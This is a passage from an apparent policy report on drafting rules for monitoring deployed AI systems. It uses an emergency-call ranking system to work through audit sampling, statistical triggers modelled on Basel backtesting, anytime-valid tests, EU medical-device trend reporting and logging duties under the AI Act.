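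In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues combined the scores of several models that do the same job. With 20 reviewed and 1,000 unreviewed cases, they estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average. Across all the metrics they tested, their estimation error was 5.1 times smaller than with the reviewed cases alone. The advantage shrinks as more cases are reviewed, and the method assumes that reviewed and unreviewed cases come from the same population. The result is impressive for 20 reviews, but 1.5 points is more than the emergency system's whole error rate.

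Other methods estimate performance without reviewed cases from the place where the system is now used. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust a model's confidence scores, separately for each type of answer, until they match its known performance on older data. They then use the adjusted scores to estimate performance on new data. In tests over six tasks and 6,572 settings, this reduced estimation error in real-world classification by 43% compared with earlier methods.

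Such estimates could give a useful early warning, but they are weak evidence of compliance because no one can tell from the new data alone whether the adjustment has stopped working. In simulations in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a method without human labels overestimated the share of positive cases by 21 percentage points in one difficult setting and 30 in another. Adding human labels for 10% of the cases removed nearly all of the bias.

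A rule can let the firm choose among these methods, as long as the rule requires a minimum number of randomly chosen, human-reviewed cases. A firm with a good AI reviewer would then reach the required precision with fewer human reviews, and a firm without one could review more calls.

### When the correct answer is late, missing or disputed

All of these calculations assume that reviewers can establish the correct answer for each sampled call, but often they can't do so immediately. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) offers statistical tests for use when correct answers arrive late or in batches, so delay doesn't prevent monitoring. But the rule must set how long a firm waits before closing a case, or firms will close cases whenever it suits them.

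Waiting longer can also distort the sample. Tang and colleagues had the records of 3,336 breast cancer patients, but they could determine whether the cancer had returned within five years for only 1,649. A patient whose cancer returned early could be classified right away, while a patient who stayed healthy could be classified only after five years of records. Dropping the unresolved cases therefore tends to make recurrence look more common than it is.

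Unresolved cases matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 19 of the 1,900 audited calls (1%) have no usable recording or crew report. If none of them was an error, the estimated miss rate stays at 40%. If all of them were, the sample contains 27 errors instead of 8, and the estimate rises to 69%. The true rate is probably much nearer 40%, but calls may lack records because something went wrong. The firm should report how many cases it could not resolve and calculate the miss rate under both assumptions.

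Reviewers also make mistakes, though Tang and colleagues assume that chart review is always correct. If clinicians wrongly marked 0.5% of correctly ranked calls as errors, they would add about 95 false cases to the 80 real missed errors, and the estimated miss rate would rise to about 58%. A sensible rule would have two clinicians judge each call separately and a third settle disagreements, and would require the firm to report how often the first two disagreed.

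The same people should review flagged and unflagged calls, without knowing which are which. In the example, dispatchers check the flagged calls immediately, while clinicians might review the audit sample weeks later with access to the crew's findings. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, warns that using two different standards of truth can bias the results in either direction.

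### Groups that disappear in the average

An acceptable average can hide a group whom the system serves badly. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 calls come through an interpreter. The system ranks 50 of these too low, and the monitor catches 10 of those errors. Among all other calls, the system ranks 150 too low, and the monitor catches 110. The overall miss rate is still 40%, but it is 80% for callers who need an interpreter and 27% for everyone else.

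The audit might not reveal this. A random sample of 1,900 unflagged calls would contain about 95 interpreted calls, perhaps four of them errors, so the group's miss rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The rule could require a larger sample from groups the drafter has reason to worry about, with weights to keep the overall estimate correct. The methods for small samples may also help. In a hospital dataset, Shanmugam and colleagues reduced the error of their estimates for separate groups by factors of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using 20 reviewed cases alone.

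### A metric fixed by law or declared by the provider

The EU AI Act leaves the metric to the provider. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found that the Act does not define accuracy, robustness or consistent performance, which are main terms in Article 15. They read accuracy as a general aim of performing well rather than a particular metric. They also point to Annex IV, on technical documentation, which requires accuracy figures both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

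Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness as concerning unintended problems, such as faults and changed conditions, and place deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Engineers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy under normal and altered conditions, so the choice of accuracy metric affects the result. If the ranking system ranked 1% of calls too low on clear phone lines and 3% on noisy ones, its developer could truthfully report that accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%, while a critic could truthfully report that the error rate tripled. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others, and compare this with research on developers who pick favourable measures of fairness.

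They suggest that "consistent" performance could mean low variance in a metric over time, with the acceptable level depending on context. Low variance alone is a weak standard, because a monitor that misses 40% of errors every month would meet it. And with audits of 1,900 calls, the estimated miss rate would vary from month to month even if the monitor never changed, so the regulator would have to separate real variation from sampling noise.

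Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle how providers choose and measure these quantities. The Act's explanation of Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, similarly calls for metrology authorities, which are responsible for reliable measurement, to help develop methods.

The alternative is to name the metric in the law. This makes firms' figures comparable, at least in principle, and stops each firm from choosing the metric that makes it look best. The EU did this for online platforms under the Digital Services Act. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), it uses reporting templates to ask platforms for "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and a description of the method used. Precision is the share of removed items that deserved removal. Recall is the share of items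 deserving removal that the software removed, or one minus the miss rate. A platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone, just as the ambulance service can't calculate a miss rate from alerts.

Naming the metrics has not made the reports easy to compare. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms gave no clear method for the statistics in their transparency reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that, in the harmonised reports, YouTube gave its metrics in two files, one for users' content and one for advertisements. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet classified none of their individual decisions as fully automated.

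For a narrow use such as emergency calls, the law should probably specify the metric, since the worst error is the same for every provider. A law that covers both hiring software and medical scanners can't sensibly specify one metric for all of them, but it can require each provider to declare its metric before the system goes into use, and to report the old and new figures side by side if it later changes the metric. In either case, the definition needs to include much more than the metric's name.

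### What the clause has to fix

Two firms can report the same metric and mean different things by it unless the clause fixes five items. For the ambulance service, it might read:

> Each quarter, the operator shall estimate the number of missed errors per 10,000 calls, and shall report the error rate, miss rate and false alarm rate from the same data. These figures shall cover all emergency calls that the system ranked, including calls that ended early. Repeated calls about the same patient within an hour count as one call. An error is a ranking at least one level less urgent than the one two clinicians, working separately and unaware of any flag, judge correct from the recording and the crew's findings. A third clinician settles disagreements. The sample shall include all flagged calls and a random selection of unflagged calls. Every unflagged call must have a known chance of selection greater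 than zero, and the estimate must take those chances into account. The 95% interval may extend no more than 20 missed errors per 10,000 calls above or below the estimate.

The population has to include awkward cases, or the firm can exclude its failures by reclassifying them. The unit matters even more for AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. An agent that makes one serious mistake in every 100-action task has an error rate of 1% per action and 100% per task.

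The sampling item rules out convenience samples, such as the calls a supervisor happened to remember. It doesn't prescribe a sample size, because the precision item does that indirectly. In the example, random samples of 1,900 unflagged calls a month would comply, with an interval of about 15 missed errors per 10,000 calls on either side of the estimated 40.

The precision item applies to missed errors per 10,000 calls rather than to the miss rate, because a precision requirement on the miss rate would require the largest audit samples for the safest systems. Suppose the developer improved the system until it made only 20 errors a month, of which the monitor still missed 40%. With the same sample, the interval for missed errors would shrink to about ±5 per 10,000 calls, but the interval for the miss rate would widen to nearly ±30 percentage points because it would be based on so few errors.

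## Setting the limit, the time window and the trigger for action

The clause above specifies what the ambulance service must measure, but not which results would require it to act. Adding a limit such as "the system shall rank no more than 1% of calls too low" is not enough, because the service can only estimate its error rate from a sample. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a random monthly sample of 2,000 calls will contain more than the permitted 20 errors about 44% of the time. An inspector who applied the limit directly to each sample would therefore find a compliant system in breach nearly every other month.

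A drafter therefore needs two numbers. The limit is the true rate that the law accepts, here 1%. The trigger is the sample result at which the operator has to act, and it must be above the limit because a sample can exceed the true rate by chance. A higher trigger misses more real declines but raises fewer false alarms about the whole system (as distinct from the monitor's false alarms about single calls). Statisticians call the chance of catching a real decline the power of the test. Power depends on the size of the decline, so a claim that a test "detects deterioration" means little without a figure for how much deterioration.

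### The Basel backtesting rule

Bank supervisors have used a trigger of this kind since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards that countries write into their own rules. It let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, and relied on backtesting (comparing a model's past predictions with what then happened) to check those models. The committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the method.

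Each day the bank's model produces a figure called value-at-risk, a level that trading losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank can build the model however it likes, within some general standards. Every quarter, it counts how many of the past year's roughly 250 trading days had a loss above that day's figure. The Committee calls these days exceptions, and a sound model should produce two or three a year.

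If exceptions are independent of each other and occur with probability p, the chance of exactly k of them in 250 days is

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a sound model, with p = 1%, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a sound model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. If p is really 2%, the same five chances are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. They add up to 43.9%, so a trigger at five exceptions would miss this model almost as often as it caught it.

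Raising the trigger to seven would cut false alarms to 1.4%, but a model with a true rate of 2% would then escape 76% of the time. No single number works well in both directions with only 250 observations, and the Committee gave this as its reason for rejecting a single threshold. It created three zones instead:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 3% | Capital multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier now |
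|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green) | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 3 | 1.50 |
| 5–9 (yellow, now amber) | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more (red) | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 4 | 2.00 |

The multiplier scaled the capital requirement that the bank's model produced. In the yellow zone it rose with each further exception. The Committee chose increases that should roughly restore the protection a sound model would have given, with something extra because large market losses are more common than simple statistics suggest. The supervisor presumed that a yellow-zone increase was due, but the bank could argue against it by showing, for example, that markets had been unusually volatile. In the red zone the increase was automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and in severe cases the supervisor could forbid the bank to use the model.

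The Basel Committee's description of where the yellow zone begins can mislead readers about the false alarm rate. The zone begins at five exceptions, the lowest number for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. A sound model enters the zone 10.8% of the time, rather than the 5% a reader might infer, because the 95% includes the chance of exactly five exceptions, which is already yellow. A drafter should state the false alarm rate directly.

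The Basel Committee's current chapter, *Internal models approach*, has replaced the 1996 document but keeps the same zone boundaries for the bank as a whole, and the proportional capital increases have barely changed. It also tests each trading desk separately. A desk has to use the supervisor's standard formula instead of the bank's model if, in a year, it has more than 12 exceptions, or more than 30 against a smaller loss figure that its losses should exceed on 2.5% of days.

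The current text also counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot calculate the profit or the risk figure, so a bank gains nothing by losing awkward records. The ambulance regulator could not simply copy this rule. If 1% of the audited calls had no usable recording and each counted as an error, the measured error rate would double, and a sound system would set off the trigger most months. The regulator would have to set a separate limit on such calls or allow for a few of them in the trigger.

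### Sizing the trigger for the emergency calls

The bank rule is limited to about 250 observations because a year has about 250 trading days. The ambulance service has 20,000 calls a month, so its sample size depends mostly on how many calls it can review. In the table below, reviewers check a random sample of all calls, and the trigger is the number of errors at which the service must act.

| Calls reviewed | Trigger | False alarms if the true rate is 1% | Detection if it doubles to 2% |
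|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 errors | 10.8% | 56% |
| 250 | 7 errors | 1.4% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 30 errors | 2% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 34 errors | 0.3% | 85% |

With 2,000 calls, the service would expect 20 errors at a rate of 1% and 40 at a rate of 2%. Each count varies by about five or six in a typical month through chance, so a trigger of 30 separates the two rates well. Smaller increases are harder to detect. If the error rate rose to 1.5%, the sample would reach 30 errors only about half the time. The drafter should openly judge whether that matters for callers' safety, because choosing a sample size without doing so settles the question by default.

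The same arithmetic applies to missed errors, which the clause in the previous section limits. Suppose the law allowed 40 missed errors per 10,000 calls. Reviewers who check 5,700 unflagged calls in a quarter would expect to find 24. A trigger of 35 would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time and catch a doubling of the missed-error rate about 98% of the time.

Under all these triggers, the operator has to act only when the sample is hard to reconcile with compliance, which gives it an incentive to keep audits small. An operator that reviews 250 calls is more likely to miss a doubled error rate than one that reviews 2,000, and it also saves money. The drafter can remove this incentive by setting a minimum statistical power as well as a maximum false alarm rate.

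Alternatively, the rule could require the operator to prove that its error rate is below 1%. At the usual 5% level of proof, a sample of 2,000 calls could then contain at most 12 errors. Small audits would hurt the operator because they rarely provide enough evidence. Even with 2,000 calls, a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail by chance about one month in five. This is probably too strict for a monthly check on a system already in use. It makes more sense as a condition for putting the system into use, when the operator has time to collect a larger sample.

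The binomial formula assumes that errors are independent. The Basel Committee made the same assumption about trading days and acknowledged that a sudden change in markets could cause several exceptions. Errors in emergency calls can also cluster, for example when a telephone exchange fails for an evening. If the service reviewed whole shifts instead of random calls, and errors tended to come in pairs, a trigger of 30 would raise false alarms about 8% of the time instead of 2%. Sampling calls at random across the month avoids most of this problem.

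A count also doesn't measure how bad each error was. A loss slightly above the bank's figure and a ruinous one each count as one exception, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about the second. Likewise, a sprained ankle ranked one level too low would count the same as a cardiac arrest ranked last. The regulator could set a second, lower trigger for the most serious errors, as long as they are common enough to count.

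### Choosing the time window

A longer window contains more data, so it reveals smaller changes, but it takes longer to do so and dilutes short failures. Suppose the service reviews 2,000 calls a month, or 24,000 a year. With a 5% false alarm rate, a test on the whole year would detect a rise from 1% to 1.2% about nine times in ten, which a test on a single month could not do. But if the error rate doubled for one month and then recovered, the average for the year would be only 1.08%. The annual test would probably miss the failure, even though about 200 additional callers would have waited too long.

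The Basel rule has the same weakness. It counts exceptions over a whole year, so if a model's true exception rate doubles today, the expected count three months from now rises only from 2.5 to about 3.1. For emergency calls, combining a monthly test for sudden failures with an annual test for slow decline seems better than using either alone. For a seasonal service, the rule also has to state whether the limit applies to every month or to the average over the year. Otherwise, an operator that exceeds the limit in January can argue that better results in July made up for it.

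### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the service audited 250 calls every month and acted on five or more errors. A sound system would pass each test with probability 89.2%. If the monthly samples are independent, it would pass all twelve with probability 0.892^12, or about 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. Even the trigger of 30 in 2,000 calls, which has a 2% false alarm rate per test, would produce at least one false alarm in about 23% of years if applied monthly.

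The easiest remedy is a stricter trigger for each test. Dividing the tolerated 5% yearly chance of a false alarm by twelve gives about 0.4% a month, which a trigger of 34 errors in 2,000 calls achieves. The stricter trigger lowers the test's power, so a single month's audit would catch a doubled error rate 85% of the time instead of 96%. Two months of audits would still catch it nearly 98% of the time.

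This remedy works only if the operator knows in advance how often it will check the results. Operators of AI systems commonly watch a dashboard that updates with every new result, and they stop to investigate when the results look bad. An ordinary significance test isn't valid under these conditions. It produces a p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that this calculation assumes a sample size fixed beforehand.

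Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. Companies often use one AI model to score another's output, and they sometimes check the scoring model by comparing its scores with human judgements. Li ran a standard test on a rolling window of such comparisons after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In a separate set of 60 runs in which the scoring model did change, 16 of the alarms came before the change.

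### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, α, however often the operator looks and whenever it decides to stop. Most of them use e-values. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and that, if nothing is wrong, averages at most 1 given everything observed so far. The operator multiplies successive e-values together and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%.

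The reasoning resembles betting on fair casino games. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however much they bet or however long they play. Jean Ville proved the general version of this in 1939. In monitoring, the operator "bets" that the system has deteriorated, and large winnings are evidence that it has.

For the ambulance service, the bet could be that the error rate is 2% and not 1%. An error is twice as likely at 2%, so each error that reviewers find multiplies the product by 0.02/0.01 = 2. A correctly ranked call is slightly less likely, so each of those multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

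0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

so the bet is fair. Suppose reviewers find 8 errors in the first 250 calls. The product is 2^8 × (0.98/0.99)^242, or about 22. That is above 20, and the service can act immediately instead of waiting for the other 1,750 calls. With 7 errors the product would be about 11, and the reviewers would carry on.

This flexibility means the test requires stronger evidence. After 2,000 calls, the product exceeds 20 only if the sample contains at least 34 errors, whereas the single test triggers action at 30. If the error rate is double from the start, the anytime-valid test raises the alarm within 2,000 calls a little over 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the single test. However, it often finishes much earlier, needing about 850 calls on average to detect the doubling.

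The bigger drawback is that the alarm is slower when a system works well for a long time and then declines. After 2,000 calls with the expected 20 errors, the product has fallen to about 0.002. If the error rate then doubles, the product has to recover first, and the alarm takes about 2,400 further calls on average instead of 850. The usual solution is to restart the test regularly, but then the guarantee no longer covers an unlimited period. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, starts a new test every month and raises the alarm when the old and new ones contradict each other. With α at 5%, that method guarantees an average of at least 20 months between false alarms. A service that restarted once a year would keep its chance of a false alarm at 5% a year.

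None of these guarantees covers detection, so a test that never raised an alarm would satisfy them all. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026), which studies an e-value method for banks' risk models, therefore treats the sample needed to detect an underestimated risk as a separate problem. A rule that accepted any "anytime-valid test" without requiring a minimum power could be met by a test that rarely detects a problem, as could a rule that accepted any significance test.

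When the number of looks at the data is known in advance, older methods may do just as well as anytime-valid ones. In Xu's simulations with 36 planned looks, anytime-valid intervals were about as wide as intervals that divided the error allowance by 36. The ambulance service could reasonably use twelve monthly tests, each with a stricter trigger. Anytime-valid methods are more useful to an operator that watches results continuously.

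### Results on deployed models

Recent results are encouraging in some settings and bad in others. In Li's experiments, the provider of a scoring model replaced it with another version without saying so. An e-value test that rescored a fixed set of human-labelled examples detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product being scored. A conventional change detector, tuned to keep false alarms low, detected the change only 8% of the time. This matters to an operator that uses an AI reviewer to extend its audits, because when the measured error rate jumps, the operator has to know whether the ranking system or the reviewer changed.

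Xu tested models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, far more people repay than a model predicts, even if it still correctly identifies who is most likely to. Xu therefore ran separate tests for the overall number of repayments and for the link between scores and outcomes. On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the first test raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. The main test for a weakened link raised no alarm for either model, although a third test, for any change in the link, signalled a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018. A wrong overall level needs only a simple correction, but if the link has weakened, someone has to review the model.

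In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used an anytime-valid test to decide when a forecasting system should adapt faster to new data. The test's false-alarm guarantee assumed that the order of the observations carried no information. On artificial data that met this condition, the test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, where the guarantee would have allowed about 7.

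Some of those alarms might have been justified, because the real data may have drifted. But Han and Qu also fed the full system artificial data without any drift, and the test raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's own error scores therefore violated the condition, although the experiment did not show which part of the process was responsible. One known source of dependence was that successive forecasts covered almost the same stretch of time. Each alarm also triggered an automatic response, and during one disturbance in a weather dataset these responses made the forecasting error about 12 times larger than it was without the test.

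An audit of randomly chosen emergency calls is an easier setting because the sampling removes much of the dependence. Still, a regulator should not accept a method's name as proof that it works. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how often the deployed version raises alarms when nothing is wrong. A rule can require this report without prescribing which test to use.

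### Article 88: a statistical trigger already in EU law

EU law on medical devices already contains a duty to act on a statistical result. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report any "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules. Casus Consulting, an advisory firm, repeats an example from draft EU guidance in which an adhesive patch starts to cause skin rashes more often.

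The manufacturer provides nearly everything needed for the test. Its technical documentation and product information must specify the foreseeable frequency or severity and the period of comparison, and its post-market surveillance plan must specify the method for determining a significant increase and the observation period. The authority may then make its own assessment and require the manufacturer to act.

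Article 88 is therefore a statistical monitoring obligation that omits most of the numbers. A drafter of AI rules might copy the way it makes a measured change the trigger, specifies the consequence and leaves the technique open. But it sets no minimum power or false alarm rate, and "statistically significant" has no fixed meaning without a false alarm rate. A manufacturer that required very strong evidence before calling an increase significant would report less often than a competitor with an identical device.

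The lack of a requirement for statistical power is the more serious gap for devices with few incidents. A manufacturer that expects two incidents a year and tests at the conventional 5% level would need to see six in a year before the increase counted as significant. If the true rate doubled to four, it would see six or more in only about one year in five. For a device with millions of uses, even a trivial increase can be statistically significant. Article 88 deals with this sensibly by also requiring an effect on benefits and risks.

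There is little evidence on how Article 88 has worked in practice. The Regulation has applied since May 2021, but the guidance on when a manufacturer must report, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), was still a draft in September 2025. According to the Commission's evaluation, as cited in the industry association MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026), reports of serious incidents rose by 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%. MedTech Europe infers that much of the reporting is redundant. That may be right, but the figures cover serious incidents, not trend reports, and a report can be useful without leading to a corrective action, for instance by ruling out a suspected fault.

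The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the Regulation. Among other changes, it would extend the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. MedTech Europe lists trend analysis among the duties manufacturers would keep, which suggests that something like Article 88 will survive. As of late November 2026, the European Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The existing wording applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

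### Matching the response to the evidence

Article 88 has one trigger and one immediate consequence, a report. The Basel zones are a better model when an operator has several possible responses, some much more drastic than others. An investigation takes a few days of staff time, so the ambulance service can tolerate an occasional false alarm. Switching off the ranking system is expensive and possibly dangerous, so it should require stronger evidence.

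With 2,000 reviewed calls a month, the zones might look like this:

| Errors found | Chance if the true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 3% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 98% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Record the result |
| 30–39 | 2% | 44% | Under 1% | Investigate and review a second sample of 2,000 |
| 40 or more | About 1 in 20,000 | 52% | Over 99% | Restrict the system, report to the regulator and investigate |

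The second sample makes decisions in the middle zone much more reliable. A sound system would reach 30 errors in both samples only about once in 2,000 attempts. If the service restricts the system after 40 errors in the first sample, or after 30 in both, it will catch a doubled error rate about 94% of the time. The rule must allow only one extra sample, because an operator that could keep drawing samples would eventually get a favorable result.

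The investigation should start with the measurement, because reviewers may have become stricter or the service may have changed the software that helps them. It should then examine the mix of calls, since a heatwave can bring in cases that have always been difficult for the system. If neither explains the errors, the system itself is the likely cause. As in the yellow zone of the Basel rule, the operator should bear the burden of proof, because it has the data and can best explain them. An innocent explanation, such as a heatwave, should not end the restrictions by itself, because it doesn't help the callers who are waiting.

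A restriction should restore the lost protection, as the Basel capital increases are supposed to do. The service could have dispatchers check every call that the system places in the lowest two categories, or return to the previous software version. It could also lower the monitor's threshold to flag 10% of calls instead of 5%, if it has enough dispatchers to review them. Given what happened to Han and Qu's forecasts, the service should test any automatic response beforehand, including its effects when the alarm is false.

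Whether to suspend a system depends on what would replace it. If dispatchers working alone would rank 3% of calls too low, switching off a system with an error rate of 2% would make callers less safe. The AI Act's duty to suspend a system that presents a risk does not include this comparison. A drafter can add it by requiring the operator to measure its fallback's performance in advance, and to suspend the restricted system if it performs worse than the fallback. A single catastrophic failure may also justify suspension, whatever the monthly count.

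The report to the regulator should not wait for the investigation to finish, since an operator could otherwise postpone it indefinitely. The report would also close the gap that Article 73 of the AI Act leaves for rising error rates.

The rule must also specify when restrictions end. Under the Basel Committee's current text, a trading desk disqualified by a related test may use its own model again only after it passes that test and has met the limits on exceptions over the previous 12 months. A year is probably too long for an ambulance service, but the rule needs some fixed condition, or the operator will lift the restrictions after the first good week.

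A clause for the ambulance service could leave the test open and still fix all of this (the figures are placeholders):

> The error rate shall not exceed 1%. The operator shall choose a test of this limit and record it before use. The operator shall demonstrate that the test has at most a 5% chance in any year of triggering restrictions while the error rate stays at 1%, and at least a 90% chance of triggering them within two months of a rise to 2%. Within one day of a trigger, the operator shall restrict the system as set out in its plan and notify the regulator. It shall report the cause within 30 days. It shall suspend the system whenever the restricted system performs worse than the tested fallback. Restrictions end after two consecutive monthly audits without a trigger, provided each audit could detect an error rate of 2% with 90% probability.

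The zones in the table would comply, and their chance of restricting a sound AI system would be less than 1% a year. An operator that preferred an anytime-valid test could use one after showing, by simulation or on past data, that the test met the same two figures.

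## Writing the logging duty

Under that clause, the ambulance service chooses its own test, counts its own errors and reports its own results. A regulator can check those results only if the service has kept suitable records, so the rule also needs a logging duty. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log "relevant" events without listing them, and a rule that named a file format or a logging product would date like any other named technique. A drafter can avoid both problems by stating what the logs must make possible:

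> An independent person shall be able, using the operator's logs and the definitions in this rule but without the operator's help, to recompute every figure the operator reports and reconstruct how the system and staff handled any single call.

### Recomputing a figure and reconstructing a case

A recomputed figure should match the reported one, apart from rounding. If the service reports 40 missed errors per 10,000 calls and an outside statistician gets 46 from the same logs, the service has made a mistake, left out some calls or applied a definition it didn't disclose. A regulator could try the recomputation on one past quarter at modest cost.

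The statistician would check the arithmetic and the choice of cases, but not the entries. If the clinicians misjudged a call, the recomputed figure would contain the same mistake. The regulator therefore also needs to review individual cases, for example by asking another clinician to listen to the recording of a disputed call.

A log is enough to reconstruct a case if it shows what the system received, what it returned and what people did next. Running the system again is unnecessary and may not reproduce the original answer, because many AI models can give different answers to the same input and the provider may have retired the version that handled the call. The test also does not depend on the model's written reasoning.

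### Which fields the log needs

A drafter can derive the fields by imagining one call and asking what an outsider could not do if an item were missing. In this invented entry, category 1 is the most urgent:

| Field | Entry | What an outsider could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Call 48213, 14 March, 21:07:32 | Count the calls in a period |
| Versions | Ranking system 4.2, monitor 1.7 | Connect a rise in errors with an update |
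| Input | Reference to the recording | Have someone else judge the call |
| Output | Category 3 | Compare the ranking with the correct one |
| Monitor score | 0.31 | See how close the monitor came to an alert |
| Alert threshold in force | 0.60 | Confirm that the monitor worked as configured |
| Human action | None | Separate the system's rankings from dispatchers' corrections |
| Later outcome | Two clinicians: category 2 | Recognise the error |
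| Audit draw | Drawn, with a chance of 1 in 10 | Weight the sample correctly |

This call is a missed error, and it counts as ten calls in the estimate because it had a 1 in 10 chance of selection. If the log has the same fields for all 20,000 calls, the statistician can identify the flagged calls by their scores and repeat the earlier calculation, which gave 120 caught errors, about 80 missed errors and a miss rate of 40%.

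The exact score is worth keeping, even though none of the reported figures uses it. If five of the eight missed errors in the audit scored above 0.30, a threshold of 0.30 would have caught about 50 of the 80. The other scores would show how many extra alerts the dispatchers would have had to handle.

Another organisation often holds the record of the later outcome. The developer may hold the ranking system's log while the ambulance service holds the crew's findings, so both need to use the same call identifier. The service should also draw the audit sample after the calls have ended, because dispatchers who knew which calls the reviewers would see might take more care over them.

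The rule's definitions can require more fields. The earlier clause counts repeated calls about one patient within an hour as one call, so the entries need a field that links them. To calculate a separate miss rate for callers who need an interpreter, the service has to record which callers used one.

Ordinary engineering advice covers most of this list. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide to Article 12, recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes by users. It doesn't mention alert thresholds or chances of selection, which matter mainly to someone who wants to calculate a miss rate.

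### The draft European standard

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is preparing a standard for Article 12 called prEN 18229-1, where "prEN" marks a draft. The May 2026 version, contained in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as a change of state of any type, or a change in a particular set of circumstances, over time. A note adds that an expected change that fails to happen is also an event. This is useful for the ambulance service, because a call that the system never ranked would count as an event.

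The definition is broad enough to cover every field in the table, but it doesn't require a provider to log them. The draft's examples of events include changes in sensor readings, computing load, security status and the accuracy of predictions. A provider might therefore log that accuracy fell from 99% to 98% without keeping the calls behind that figure, and an outsider couldn't check it.

The logs must serve the three purposes in Article 12, and remote biometric identification has extra requirements. The provider decides how much traceability suits the system's intended purpose. A table in the draft sets further duties, such as longer retention, for particular kinds of hazard.

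CEN defines traceability as the ability to trace the system and its history. A note specifies that, for Article 12, the system's automatically generated logs must allow someone to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider must be able to use that account to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

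This is close to the second half of the recomputation test but weaker on the first half. The ranking system could be the right version and be used only for emergency calls, yet still rank 3% of those calls too low. A drafter who wants to make an error rate binding also has to add the link to ground truth, which automatic logs lack.

The draft's requirements for choosing events include a subclause on "continual reassessment of events to log". According to the international draft standard on logging, described in the next part, this is necessary because developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running" and what matters can change later. For example, the ambulance service might discover that many errors come from noisy phone lines and start recording line quality.

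Reassessment can also damage the record. If the service replaced its five urgency categories with four in June, nobody could compare May with July unless the service had recorded how the old categories mapped to the new ones. The rule should let operators add fields freely, require them to date every change, and forbid them to drop any field used to calculate the regulated figure.

### How ISO/IEC 24970 fits in

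ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are responsible for the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, this standard supplies the technical specification, and the European standard connects it to the AI Act. CEN's draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content can form part of the draft's own requirements.

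The draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) sorts the triggers for logging into three groups: operation (software errors, unusual inputs and user requests), automated monitoring (signs of attack, bias or drift) and human oversight (interventions by people). According to the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German technology association, the information to record includes error codes, severity, failed operations, attempts to recover, timestamps and component identifiers.

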